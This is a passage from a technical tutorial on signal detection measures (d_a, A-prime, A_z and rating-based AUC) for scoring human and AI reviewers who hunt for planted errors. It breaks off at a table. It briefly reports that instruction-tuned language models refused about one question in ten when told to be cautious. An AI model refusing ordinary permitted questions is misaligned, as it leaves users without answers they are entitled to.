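$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(z(H) - s \cdot z(F)\bigr)$$

If s is 1, this reduces to d-prime. The s inside the bracket has to multiply z(F). Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, defines s as it is defined here but prints the formula with s multiplying z(H). In the example above, that version would give 1.82 in the second row and 0.85 in the third, a bigger swing than d-prime's. (The printed formula would be correct if s stood for the flawed width over the clean width, which may be how the slip came about.)

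Unequal variances have little effect on d-prime when the criterion is neutral. With a slope of 0.6 and c = 0, d-prime is only about 3% higher than d_a. Most of the problems arise when comparing reviewers or conditions with different criteria, which is the situation d-prime was meant to handle.

### Slopes in practice

The best evidence on slopes comes from recognition memory, where people study a list of words and then say whether each word in a test is old or new. The slope averages about 0.8, meaning that the evidence for old words is about 25% more variable than the evidence for new ones. Some slopes are as low as 0.5, and others are above 1.

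A slope of 0.8 shows that the curves differ in width only if both are normal. Rouder, Pratte and Morey questioned how much we can learn about the underlying curves from such data. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, replied with evidence that doesn't depend on fitting an ROC curve. When people rated items on a 20-point confidence scale, the standard deviation of the ratings for new items was about 0.80 times that for old items, almost exactly the ratio estimated from the ROC. This makes the unequal-width model more credible, although the comparison assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal in size.

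In other tasks the widths seem equal. Brady and colleagues found strong support for the equal-variance model in a visual working memory task where people judge whether a display has changed. Equal widths are also more plausible when people choose between two patterns, such as upward and downward motion, than when they decide whether something is there at all. Looking for an error seems closer to deciding whether something is there.

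In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets, with 1,152 participants after exclusions, in which people said whether a faint pattern or letter was present. They estimated the widths of the "present" and "absent" curves once from confidence ratings and once from response times, assuming that faster answers reflect stronger evidence. In the confidence-based estimates, the "present" curve was on average 1.52 times as wide as the "absent" curve, a slope of about 0.66. Mean d-prime was 1.85, while mean d_a was 1.43 from confidence and 1.36 from response times. The stricter a person's criterion was, the more d-prime tended to exceed d_a.

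Unequal widths may not account for the whole gap between d-prime and d_a. With a slope of 0.66 and a neutral criterion, d-prime should be only about 2% higher, but it was 29% higher. Strict criteria explain some of the difference. Miyoshi and colleagues suggest that d_a is also lower because people's confidence and speed track their accuracy less closely than the model predicts. Part of d-prime's apparent overestimate may therefore come from noise in the ratings. In three of the datasets, the difficulty was also adjusted as people went along, which could have made the "present" curve look wider than it would at a fixed difficulty.

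A March 2026 study by Cacioli estimated slopes for language models. Three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, for a total of 168,000 answers. Cacioli measured evidence by the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer, and counted a correct answer as the "signal". The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, ranging from 0.52 to 0.87. The two models with instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) had lower slopes than the one without.

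Applying these numbers to AI reviewers would be a mistake, because the models weren't looking for errors in anyone's work. The study measured the probability the models assigned to their own answers, which partly reflects how fluent the answers were. In a spot check, the automatic scoring also missed 30% of correct answers, so the "incorrect" group contained many correct ones.

Cacioli also fitted the unequal-width model directly, which should have given the same s as the slopes but didn't. For the model without instruction tuning, on one set of questions, the slope was 0.78, which implies that correct answers had the wider curve, but the fitted value was 1.17, which implies that incorrect answers did. Cacioli attributes the disagreement to curves that aren't quite normal, and mainly to the instruction-tuned models, but the gap was largest for the model without instruction tuning. The 42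 slopes below 1 are therefore weaker evidence of unequal widths than they seem.

The study also found that it isn't easy to shift a language model's criterion without changing anything else. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion, but it also changed the answers and increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, even as accuracy fell. Instructions to be more or less cautious didn't produce orderly shifts. The cautious instruction made the two instruction-tuned models refuse about one question in ten and appeared to reduce their sensitivity. A researcher who wants to trace an AI reviewer's ROC curve by telling the reviewer to be stricter should first check that the instruction changes only the criterion.

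### The case for replacing d-prime

With a slope of 0.8, if two conditions differ in criterion by half a standard deviation, their d-primes will differ by 0.1 for that reason alone. This artefact is small, but, as with percent correct, researchers with a large enough sample will mistake it for a difference in sensitivity.

Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein (2024), in the first part of *Stop using d′ and start using da*, measured how often this would happen. They simulated 1,476 scenarios 10,000 times each. Every simulated participant had exactly the same evidence in two conditions and only the criterion shifted, so a sound index should have produced a significant difference about 5% of the time. D-prime matched that rate when the curves were normal and equally wide. When the widths were unequal, its error rate rose with the number of participants and trials. At 100 participants and 256 trials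 per condition, it was 100%, or 98% to 99% in some of the scenarios with the smallest shift in criterion.

To calculate d_a, Levi and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each participant from simulated confidence ratings. The error rate for d_a stayed near 5% in most scenarios with normal curves, whatever their widths. It was usually higher when the curves were rectangular, and it reached about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, too few to estimate each person's slope precisely. When the widths were equal, d-prime usually had the lower error rate because it doesn't require estimating a slope.

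A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so for the second part, Levi and colleagues recruited 1,485 people for a memory experiment with two rounds. In each round, they studied 63 words and then judged 126, half of them old, on a six-point confidence scale. Before one test they heard that about 30% of the words would be old, and before the other that about 70% would be. This moved the share of "old" answers from 41% to 60%. The mean slope was 0.799.

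Levi and colleagues then divided the 960 people who remained after exclusions into "experiments" of various sizes, repeated the division 5,000 times, and counted how often each index showed a significant difference between the two rounds:

| People per experiment | H − F | d-prime | A-prime | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.3% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 27.0% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 6.1% |
| 96 | 51.8% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 8.9% |
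| 192 | 85.5% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 14.6% |

The case against d-prime is strong for this task, since with 192 people a test using it would falsely show a difference in memory about four times out of five. The case for d_a is less complete. Levi and colleagues describe its error rate as approximately 5%, but in the largest experiments it was almost three times that. They attribute this to imprecise slopes and suggest either using a stricter significance threshold of 2.5% for experiments with about 100 people or running more trials per person.

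The test may also have favoured d_a. The experimenters ran seven pilot studies to find a design with equal sensitivity in both rounds, and judged equality by comparing ROC curves, which also supply the slope used to calculate d_a. They excluded more than a third of the participants, including 269 who used too few points on the confidence scale for the calculation. They had no data on how often d_a detects a real difference in sensitivity.

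Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory*, which objects to the assumption of normal curves that d-prime and d_a share. It attributes the assumption's popularity more to historical convenience than to theoretical necessity. An earlier version of the paper proposes replacing the normal curve with the Gumbel distribution for minima, which has a long left tail.

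The shape of the curve matters because two Gumbel curves of equal width also produce a z-ROC slope below 1. When one is the other shifted to the right, H equals F raised to a fixed power. With a power of 0.3, a false-alarm rate of 7% goes with a hit rate of 45%, and 40% goes with 76%. The slope between those two points is 0.68, so an analyst who assumed normal curves would wrongly infer that the widths differ. D_a might still be a decent summary of such data.

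### When the slope is unknown

There is no established slope for reviewers who write critiques, whether people or AI models. Planted errors vary, which gives some reason to expect a slope below 1. But the slope could be above 1 if the errors were equally blatant and each was so obvious that the ordinary differences between documents hardly mattered. Using the 0.8 from memory research instead of 1 would also be an untested assumption.

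What an analyst can do is calculate d_a for a range of slopes and see which conclusions survive. For the three reviewers, assuming that they share the same slope:

| Slope s | Strict | Lenient | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| 1.0 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.99 |
| 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.98 |

Careful ranks first in every row, and would for any slope between about 0.31 and 3.2. Strict and Lenient tie only at a slope of exactly 1. Lenient is the better detector at lower slopes, and Strict is better at higher ones. The experimenters would need more than one point on each reviewer's curve to settle the order.

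## A-prime and why it is not assumption-free

Both d-prime and d_a depend on the shapes of evidence curves, which can't be inferred from a single pair of rates. To avoid this problem, Pollack and Norman (1964), in *A non-parametric analysis of recognition experiments*, proposed estimating the area under a reviewer's ROC curve without assuming any particular distribution of evidence. Later researchers called this estimate A-prime.

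Suppose a reviewer sees two documents, one flawed and one clean, and has to say which is flawed. David Green showed in 1964 that an unbiased reviewer's share of correct choices equals the area under the yes/no ROC curve, whatever the distributions of evidence. The area is 0.5 for a reviewer who is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Measuring the area requires the whole curve, but a yes/no study usually provides only one point on it.

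### Building the area from one point

Strict's point on the ROC plane is at F = 0.11 and H = 0.60. Draw one straight line from the bottom left corner to that point and another from the point to the top right corner. Strict could reach any place on these lines without reading more carefully. Withdrawing half of the flags at random would give a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, which is halfway along the first line. Flagging half of the remaining documents at random would give 80% and 55.5%, halfway along the second. A well-behaved ROC curve shouldn't do worse than random flagging, so it can't run below either line. The area under the two lines is

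$$\frac{1 + H - F}{2}$$

which for Strict is 0.745.

Extending both lines through the point to the edges of the square marks off a region in the top left corner, above both lines, that the curve can't enter. If it did, Strict could mix performance at a point there with random flagging and get more hits than the observed 60% at the same false-alarm rate. This region has an area of 0.061.

That leaves two triangles, one on each side of the point, which the true curve may include wholly, partly or not at all. Their areas are

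$$\text{left} = \frac{F(H-F)}{2(1-F)} \qquad\qquad \text{right} = \frac{(1-H)(H-F)}{2H}$$

or 0.030 and 0.163 for Strict. Pollack and Norman added half of the two triangles to the area under the lines, which gives 0.745 + 0.097 = 0.842. In 1971 J. B. Grier published a formula that does all of this in one step for any reviewer whose hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate:

$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(H-F)(1+H-F)}{4H(1-F)}$$

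Lenient also scores 0.842, because the two triangles just change places, and Careful scores 0.905.

When F is higher than H, the analyst has to swap the two rates in the fraction and subtract the fraction from one half. Otherwise, the formula can give an impossible negative area. For a reviewer with a hit rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, it gives −0.30 instead of the correct 0.27.

### How A-prime became popular

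Hardly anyone used the index at first. Only two papers cited Pollack and Norman between 1964 and 1969, and Pollack wrote one of them. Use grew quickly after Grier's formula made the calculation easy. Macmillan and Creelman (*Triangles in ROC space*, 1996) searched for every article from 1970 to 1994 that cited Pollack and Norman, Grier, or a 1970 paper by William Hodos on B″, a companion measure of the criterion. They found 403 articles across animal behaviour, neuroscience, perception, memory and clinical psychology. Of the 290 that cited Grier, only 74 also cited one of the original papers.

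Macmillan and Creelman read a sample of 40 articles to find out why researchers chose A-prime and B″. In 28 of them, researchers used one of these measures to analyse data. In 25 of those 28, they justified the choice by saying that the measures were "nonparametric" or made no assumptions about distributions, and in the other three they gave no reason. Six more articles mentioned the measures in passing. The last six were theoretical, and four of those questioned the claim that the measures were nonparametric.

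### The curve behind the formula

Pollack and Norman constructed A-prime without referring to any distribution. Macmillan and Creelman argue that this tells us only how Pollack and Norman arrived at the formula, not what it implies. They compare them to a pitcher who invents a curve ball without knowing any aerodynamics, even though the ball still obeys the laws of physics.

The way to find out what A-prime implies is the same as for H − F and percent correct, which is to hold the index constant and see how H must change with F. Macmillan and Creelman rewrite the formula as

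$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,p\left(1 - \frac{1}{OR}\right)$$

Here p is the proportion of correct verdicts in a study with equal numbers of flawed and clean items, (1 + H − F)/2. OR is the odds ratio, which compares the odds that the reviewer flags a flawed item with the odds that the reviewer flags a clean one:

$$OR = \frac{H/(1-H)}{F/(1-F)}$$

For Strict, p is 0.745 and OR is 12.1, which gives 0.842 again.

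Each ingredient belongs to a different model of the reviewer. A constant odds ratio corresponds to logistic distributions, which are bell curves with slightly heavier tails than the normal. If a logistic curve with mean μ describes the evidence, the odds of exceeding a criterion k are e^(μ − k). Dividing the odds for flawed items by the odds for clean ones cancels k, so the odds ratio depends only on the distance between the two means. A constant p corresponds to rectangular distributions, in which every strength of evidence within some range is equally likely, and the ROC curve is a straight line.

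Near chance, p stays close to one half and most of the variation in A-prime comes from the odds ratio, so the implied ROC curve is nearly logistic. For a very good reviewer, the odds ratio is so large that 1/OR hardly matters, so A-prime depends almost entirely on p and the curve is nearly straight. The next table compares the curve for an A-prime of 0.95 with the curve of area 0.95 produced by two normal distributions with equal variance.

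| F | H, if A′ stays at 0.95 | H, on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For A-prime to stay constant at 0.95, a reviewer would have to be able to catch 80% of flawed documents with no false alarms, or all of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The ROC curve implied by this constant A-prime has an area of about 0.98 under it, so A-prime does not equal the area under its own implied curve.

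Macmillan and Creelman see some good news in the logistic part, because real ROC data often fit distributions of that kind. Real data don't support the rectangular part, so they consider A-prime especially unsuitable when performance is high. It is also odd for the shape of the evidence to depend on how good the reviewer is. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, point out that no current theory of recognition or detection has this feature. (Strictly, an ROC curve doesn't determine a unique pair of distributions, because stretching the evidence scale changes their shapes and leaves H and F alone. A-prime therefore commits the researcher to a shape of ROC curve, which is still an assumption.)

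Macmillan and Creelman invented another index to show how easily geometry can bring in such an assumption. They multiplied the areas of the two right-angled triangles formed by adding the excluded corner to each of the uncertain triangles. The product is exactly 1/(4 × OR), so the index appears theory-free but is equivalent to the logistic model's measure of sensitivity. They published it to stop anyone from seriously proposing it as nonparametric.

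A-prime also makes the equal-width assumption. Like d-prime's, its implied curve is symmetrical about the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so Strict and Lenient tie on both indices even if the widths differ.

### Smith's correction and the correction of it

Researchers usually described A-prime as the average of the smallest and largest possible areas under a well-behaved curve through the point. *Clarification of Sensitivity Measure A* (Smith, 1995) showed that this is wrong and proposed A″, an index meant to fit the description. *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity* (Zhang and Mueller, 2005) then identified an error in Smith's calculations and introduced a corrected index, called A.

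The usual description has a problem because no well-behaved curve can include both uncertain triangles in full. To include the whole left triangle, the curve would have to approach the point along the shallower of the two extended lines, and to include the whole right triangle, it would have to leave along the steeper one. Its slope would therefore increase at the point, but the slope of a well-behaved curve never increases from left to right.

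The largest area instead lies under a single straight line through the point. When F is below 0.5 and H above it, the best line has a slope of (1 − H)/F. It cuts off a triangle of area 2F(1 − H) in the top left corner, so the largest possible area is 1 − 2F(1 − H). Averaging this with the smallest area, (1 + H − F)/2, gives the first line of the formula below. The other two lines cover points where that slope would take the line outside the square. MRC CBU's *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics*, a page from a research unit in Cambridge, gives all three cases as code:

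$$A = \begin{cases} \dfrac{3}{4} + \dfrac{H-F}{4} - F(1-H) & \text{if } F \le 0.5 \le H \\[2ex] \dfrac{3}{4} + \dfrac{H-F}{4} - \dfrac{F}{4H} & \text{if } F \le H \le 0.5 \\[2ex] \dfrac{3}{4} + \dfrac{H-F}{4} - \dfrac{1-H}{4(1-F)} & \text{if } 0.5 \le F \le H \end{cases}$$

Strict and Lenient both get 0.829 and Careful gets 0.894, slightly less than their A-primes.

The corrected index is a true midpoint, but nothing in the data makes the midpoint more likely than any other value in the range. The area could be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.912 for Strict and from 0.840 to 0.949 for Careful. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from one point each whether Careful's area is larger than Strict's without assuming something about the shapes of the curves. An index that avoided such assumptions would have to report the whole range.

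### The normal alternative from a single point

A researcher who wants an area from one pair of rates can also get one from d-prime. Pick a flawed document and a clean one at random. Under the equal-variance normal model, the difference between their strengths of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The flawed document therefore has the stronger evidence with probability

$$A_z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

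A_z (read "A-sub-z") is the area under the normal ROC curve through the point. When calculated from a single point, it contains the same information as d-prime and requires the same assumption of equal widths. The next table gives all three area indices for the reviewers from the earlier examples. The first four reviewers have a d-prime of about 1.48 and differ only in criterion.

| Reviewer | H | F | A′ | A | A_z |
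|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.853 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.852 |
| Midway | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.851 | 0.832 | 0.852 |
| Lenient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.852 |
| Careful | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.920 |

A_z stays constant over the first four rows because the example assumes the model that A_z is based on. (The 0.853 comes from rounding to whole documents.) If that model is right, A-prime understates the very strict reviewer's ability. It gives this reviewer the same score as someone with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, whose d-prime is only 1.05.

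But the model may be wrong. If the evidence curves are normal and the z-ROC slope is 0.76 instead of 1, those two reviewers have the same d_a, and A-prime gives the right answer by luck. Memory researchers usually find a similar slope of 0.8, which helps explain why A-prime has sometimes looked like the safer choice.

### Accuracy across the ROC plane

If the reviewer judges each document independently, the numbers of hits and false alarms in a yes/no test follow binomial distributions, so we can calculate how far off each index will be on average for any true ROC curve. These calculations, made over the whole ROC plane with 8 to 512 documents of each kind, give little reason to choose A-prime.

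When the evidence curves are normal and equally wide, neither A-prime nor A_z is clearly more accurate with 16 documents of each kind. With larger samples A_z is more accurate, especially if H or F is close to 0 or 1. As documents are added, A_z approaches the true area, while A-prime approaches a slightly different number (for Strict, 0.842 instead of 0.852). A_z also tends to vary a little less from sample to sample, although this depends on where the point lies.

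When the widths differ, both indices are biased and larger samples don't help much. With a slope of 0.6 and 256 documents of each kind, the error in A_z often exceeds 10%. Each index is closer to the true value in some parts of the ROC plane, and A_z is closer over a slightly larger part.

This conflicts with a 1993 paper by W. Donaldson, who found A-prime more robust than d-prime when the widths are unequal. Donaldson compared the percentage errors of the two indices, but they are on different scales. D-prime has no upper limit, while the area for any reviewer better than chance is between 0.5 and 1. For example, a reviewer with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 90% has a d-prime of 1.04 and an A_z of 0.77. An estimate of half that d-prime would be 50% too low, but the same estimate converted to an area would be 0.64, which is only 16% too low. Most of A-prime's advantage disappears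 when it is compared with A_z, which is also an area.

### False differences and false interactions

Using A-prime can lead researchers to report effects that don't exist. In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008) simulated experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different criteria, then tested for a difference with several indices. According to Rhodes and colleagues' summary, an index that didn't match the model used to generate the data typically showed a significant difference more than 20% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. A-prime's false positive rate was high whichever model generated the data, and the 2008 paper advises against using it in any situation.

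The indices were about equally good at detecting real differences in sensitivity, so A-prime's main fault in these simulations was producing false differences. Levi and colleagues later repeated the 2008 simulations and confirmed the pattern. They also noted that other papers had cited the original only 97 times by then.

Rhodes and colleagues studied a different kind of mistake, which can occur even if everyone has the same criterion. They simulated experiments with two groups and two conditions, and tested whether the difference between conditions was larger in one group than in the other (an interaction). In error detection, the question might be whether a checklist helps novice reviewers more than experts.

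Suppose the checklist raises d-prime by exactly 1 in both groups, and everyone has a neutral criterion:

| | d′ without checklist | d′ with checklist | A′ without | A′ with | Gain in A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 | 2 | 0.777 | 0.906 | 0.129 |
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 0.906 | 0.964 | 0.058 |

A researcher using A-prime would conclude that the checklist helps novices more than twice as much. Rhodes and colleagues simulated data with normal, equally wide evidence curves and no interaction in d-prime. With 24 people per group and large effects of both group and condition, A-prime still showed a significant interaction about 80% of the time, and H − F about 70% of the time. More participants made the problem worse. When the effects of group and condition were small, the rates stayed near 5%.

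D-prime did better because the simulated data matched its assumptions, but it still gave misleading results when the best group had nearly perfect scores. When Rhodes and colleagues generated data from a threshold model, in which people either detect an item or guess, d-prime usually produced more false interactions than A-prime. With 48 people per group, d-prime's error rate exceeded 80% in some cases.

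A_z has the same problem as A-prime, rising by 0.161 for novices and 0.062 for experts in the checklist example. Whether the checklist helps both groups equally depends partly on the scale. It adds the same distance between the evidence curves for both groups, but more correct choices for novices if the task is to pick the flawed document from a pair. Researchers should say which scale matters for their question before interpreting an interaction, particularly when the effect shrinks as performance approaches its ceiling.

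Rhodes and colleagues discuss a 2015 study in which Isella and colleagues tested whether older adults have trouble remembering which colour went with which shape, beyond any trouble remembering colours or shapes alone. The interaction between age group and condition was significant with A-prime but not with percent correct. Isella and colleagues avoided what may have been a false conclusion because they corrected for multiple comparisons and dismissed the crucial contrast. Rhodes and colleagues think percent correct was the more suitable index, since earlier experiments with similar tasks had found straight ROC curves.

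### What remains in its favour

A-prime can be calculated from just one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Its false-positive rate is not always higher than d-prime's, and was slightly lower in the memory experiment by Levi and colleagues.

A-prime also gives a finite answer when H is 1 or F is 0, so it needs no correction like the log-linear one, but the answer can be misleading. If H is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − F/4, and any change in false alarms counts as a change in sensitivity. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, A-prime would have fallen from about 0.90 to 0.85 when the AI overseers saw a detailed account instead of none, even though corrected d-prime rose.

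A-prime can give stranger results when a reviewer flags few or no documents. If a reviewer flags none of 200 documents, A-prime is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and analysts normally enter 0.5. If the reviewer then flags one document that happens to be flawed, A-prime jumps to 0.75, as does Zhang and Mueller's A. A_z with the log-linear correction gives 0.61, which seems more sensible for a single correct flag.

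AI papers from 2025 and 2026 still report A-prime. If they also report H and F, readers can calculate d-prime or A_z and check how the conclusions change under different slopes. Readers can't recover the rates from A-prime alone, because an A-prime of 0.842 is compatible with Strict, Lenient and every other point on the implied curve.

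## The area under an ROC curve built from confidence ratings

A-prime and A_z estimate the area under a reviewer's ROC curve from a single point. If reviewers also rate how sure they are that each document is flawed, the experimenter gets several points from the same reading and has to guess much less of the curve. The area under a curve traced this way is the AUC, which machine-learning papers often call AUROC.

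### From ratings to a curve

Suppose a reviewer called Rater X reads 100 flawed and 100 clean documents and rates each one from 5 (surely flawed) to 1 (surely sound). Each level of the scale can stand in for a criterion. If Rater X flagged only the documents rated 5, the hit rate would be 40% and the false-alarm rate 5%. Flagging the 4s as well would raise them to 60% and 15%. Adding one level at a time gives the whole set of points:

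| Rating | Flawed | Clean | H, flagging this level and above | F | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.380 |

The curve starts at the bottom left corner and joins the points with straight lines. The strip under each line is a trapezoid, so its area is its width times its average height. For the third row, that is (0.30 − 0.15) × (0.60 + 0.75)/2, or 0.101. The areas of the five strips add up to 0.789.

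A study that collects verdicts and confidence ratings can combine them on one scale by making the ratings positive for one verdict and negative for the other, as Kornbrot (2005) does in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*. For example, "flawed, 90% sure" becomes +90, "sound, 90% sure" becomes −90, and low-confidence verdicts fall near zero.

### What the area means

Rater X's documents form 10,000 possible pairs of one flawed and one clean document. The flawed document has the higher rating in 7,150 pairs, the two tie in 1,475, and the clean document has the higher rating in 1,375. Counting each tie as half gives (7,150 + 737.5)/10,000, which is 0.789 again. The AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen flawed document is rated higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

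The two calculations agree because the height of the curve is the share of flawed documents above some criterion, and each step to the right lets in a few more clean documents. Averaging the height over the horizontal axis is the same as setting the criterion at each clean document in turn and asking what share of flawed documents lie above it. In symbols, with x for the strength of evidence and f for the density of the clean distribution,

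$$AUC = \int_0^1 H\,dF = \int P(x_{\text{flawed}} > k)\, f_{\text{clean}}(k)\,dk = P(x_{\text{flawed}} > x_{\text{clean}})$$

Green's theorem follows directly. It states that the area under the ROC curve equals the share of correct choices a reviewer makes when picking the flawed document from a pair, provided the reviewer doesn't favour the one on the left or the one read first. Such a reviewer is right whenever x_flawed exceeds x_clean.

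Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, pointed out that this is also the quantity behind the Wilcoxon test, which gives the area a standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_f - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_f\, n_c}}$$

A is the area, and n_f and n_c are the numbers of flawed and clean documents. Q₁ is the chance that two random flawed documents both outrank one random clean document, and Q₂ is the chance that one random flawed document outranks two random clean ones. For Rater X, Q₁ is 0.663 and Q₂ is 0.685, which gives a standard error of 0.032. Even with 200 documents, the 95% interval for A runs from about 0.73 to 0.85.

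Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, use Green's result to argue that memory researchers should stop collecting yes/no answers alone. In their example, based on real memory data, Tim recognises 90% of old objects with a false-alarm rate of 50%, and John recognises 80% with a false-alarm rate of 15%. John scores higher on d-prime, A-prime and percent correct. But their full distributions of memory strength show that with a stricter criterion Tim would have recognised 85% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, beating John on both rates. In a choice between an old and a new object, Tim would be right 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%.

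Forced choice is an attractive design for error detection too, but the theorem holds only if the reviewer has the same evidence in the forced-choice and rating tasks. Cacioli gave language models a four-way choice between answers to trivia questions, and one model chose correctly 97.5% of the time, equivalent to a d-prime of 3.31, but its d_a from ratings was only 1.39. Picking the right answer from a list is a different task from judging an answer the model has just produced. Pairs of documents could cause a similar problem if they are two versions of the same paper, because the reviewer can compare them line by line and find the altered sentence without having doubted it. The flawed and clean documents in a pair should therefore be different papers.

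### Straight lines or a fitted curve

The straight lines between the points cut off some of the area, because a real ROC curve probably bows above them. One can instead fit the normal model with unequal widths. For Rater X, a least-squares line through the four z-transformed points has a slope of 0.81, and the corresponding curve has an area of 0.801 under it, compared with 0.789 from the trapezoids.

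Hanley and McNeil found a similar gap in real data. One reader used a five-point scale to rate the CT scans of 109 patients, 51 of whom had an abnormality. The trapezoid area was 0.893, and two ways of fitting the normal model gave 0.905 and 0.911. They expected the trapezoids to underestimate the area because a reader can manage only five or six categories. Finer ratings produce fewer ties, so the choice of method matters less.

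A fitted curve can also give a very misleading area. In Cacioli's study, at a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B had the lowest trapezoid AUC of the three models on trivia questions, at 0.71 against 0.77 and 0.84 for the others. It also had the highest fitted d_a, at 1.97, which would imply an area of about 0.92. When Cacioli regrouped the answers into bins with equal numbers in each, the AUCs barely changed, but Mistral's d_a fell to between 1.45 and 1.59. The fitted value is therefore probably the less reliable one. When the trapezoid and fitted areas differ by more than a few hundredths, it is worth plotting the points before trusting either.

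### What silence does to the area

This method requires a rating for every document, including those the reviewer has no complaint about. Suppose Rater X comments only on the documents that deserve a 5 or a 4 and says nothing about the other 125. The experimenter cannot rank those 125, so they all tie. The curve then runs straight from the second point to the top right corner, and the area falls from 0.789 to 0.740, even though Rater X has read the same documents and formed the same opinions.

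The size of the loss depends on how readily the reviewer speaks up:

| Rater X gives a rating to | Documents left unrated | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| only the 5s | 155 | 0.675 |
| 5s and 4s | 125 | 0.740 |
| 5s, 4s and 3s | 95 | 0.774 |
| everything | 0 | 0.789 |

So the AUC still depends on the criterion, a problem that ratings were supposed to solve. If one AI reviewer comments on almost everything and another only on serious problems, the first can get a higher AUC without being more sensitive.

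Leaving the silent documents out of the analysis is worse. Among the 75 documents that Rater X rated 5 or 4, the area is 0.667, which measures only how well Rater X ranks documents that already looked suspicious. Fitting the normal model to the two remaining points does better here, with an area of 0.80, but mostly because the example happens to suit the model. Two points are too few to test the fit, and the model has to supply the curve over 85% of the horizontal axis.

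This mistake is easy to make in critique tasks because reviewers naturally attach confidence to claims, so a document gets as many ratings as the reviewer makes claims about it, which may be six or none. *Binormal model*, a chapter from an online textbook, explains that the fitted normal model in radiology assumes exactly one rating per case. Another chapter, *Search and classification performances*, describes a way to collect ratings for particular places in an image. The experimenter points to the suspicious spot and asks about it, and does the same with a similar spot on images of healthy patients. Experimenters could do this with passages of a paper, although the reviewer would no longer have to find the error.

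A simpler remedy is to end every review with the same question, such as "How likely is it that this document contains a serious error?", and to require an answer even when the critique is empty. The highest confidence given to any single claim is a poor substitute, because documents with empty critiques remain tied and longer critiques have more chances to include a very confident claim.

### The claim that AUC needs no assumptions

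Green's theorem makes no assumption about distributions, so Kornbrot prefers to call the area "distribution free" rather than "nonparametric". Kornbrot reanalysed data from four people who judged line lengths and rated their confidence on a 100-point scale, and found that area measures were the most consistent of those compared. But an AUC still depends on assumptions about the ratings and the documents.

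The area under the curve (AUC) assumes that a rating means the same thing whenever it appears. It uses only the order of the ratings, so it is unaffected if a reviewer's "90% sure" is right only 60% of the time, or if the reviewer never goes above 3. Differences between reviewers matter if the experimenter pools their ratings. Suppose one reviewer gives every flawed document a 5 and every clean one a 4, while another gives every flawed document a 2 and every clean one a 1. Each has a perfect AUC of 1. If they read equal shares of the documents, their pooled AUC is 0.75, because the second reviewer's flawed documents rank below the first reviewer's clean ones. Brady and colleagues cite evidence that such response habits are stable within a person, so they won't average out over a long session. The safe procedure is to calculate an AUC for each reviewer and then average them.

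A single reviewer can also be inconsistent. If the reviewer's standard for a 4 drifts during the afternoon, documents end up in the wrong order and the area shrinks, even if the reviewer could still have told any two of them apart. Kornbrot adds that the boundaries between ratings may vary by different amounts. If the extreme ones vary more than the middle ones, the z-ROC will bend, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the bend to the shape of the evidence distributions.

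An AUC also depends on the documents used to measure it. Cacioli compared the probabilities that models gave to correct answers with those they gave to wrong ones. With the models' own wrong answers, d_a was close to 0 in most conditions, but with wrong answers picked at random it was between 1.7 and 3.4. Under the normal model, these values correspond to areas of about 0.5 and 0.88 to 0.99. A study whose clean papers are plainly excellent, or whose planted errors are absurd, will produce a high AUC that is weak evidence of performance on harder material.

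### Crossing curves and partial areas

Ranking reviewers by AUC is straightforward if one curve lies above the other everywhere, but often neither does. Suppose Rater Y reads the same documents as Rater X and gives the clean ones the same number of each rating, but rates 20 of the flawed ones 5, 30 of them 4, 35 of them 3, 13 of them 2 and 2 of them 1.

| Flagging | F for both | H, Rater X | H, Rater Y |
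|---|---|---|---|
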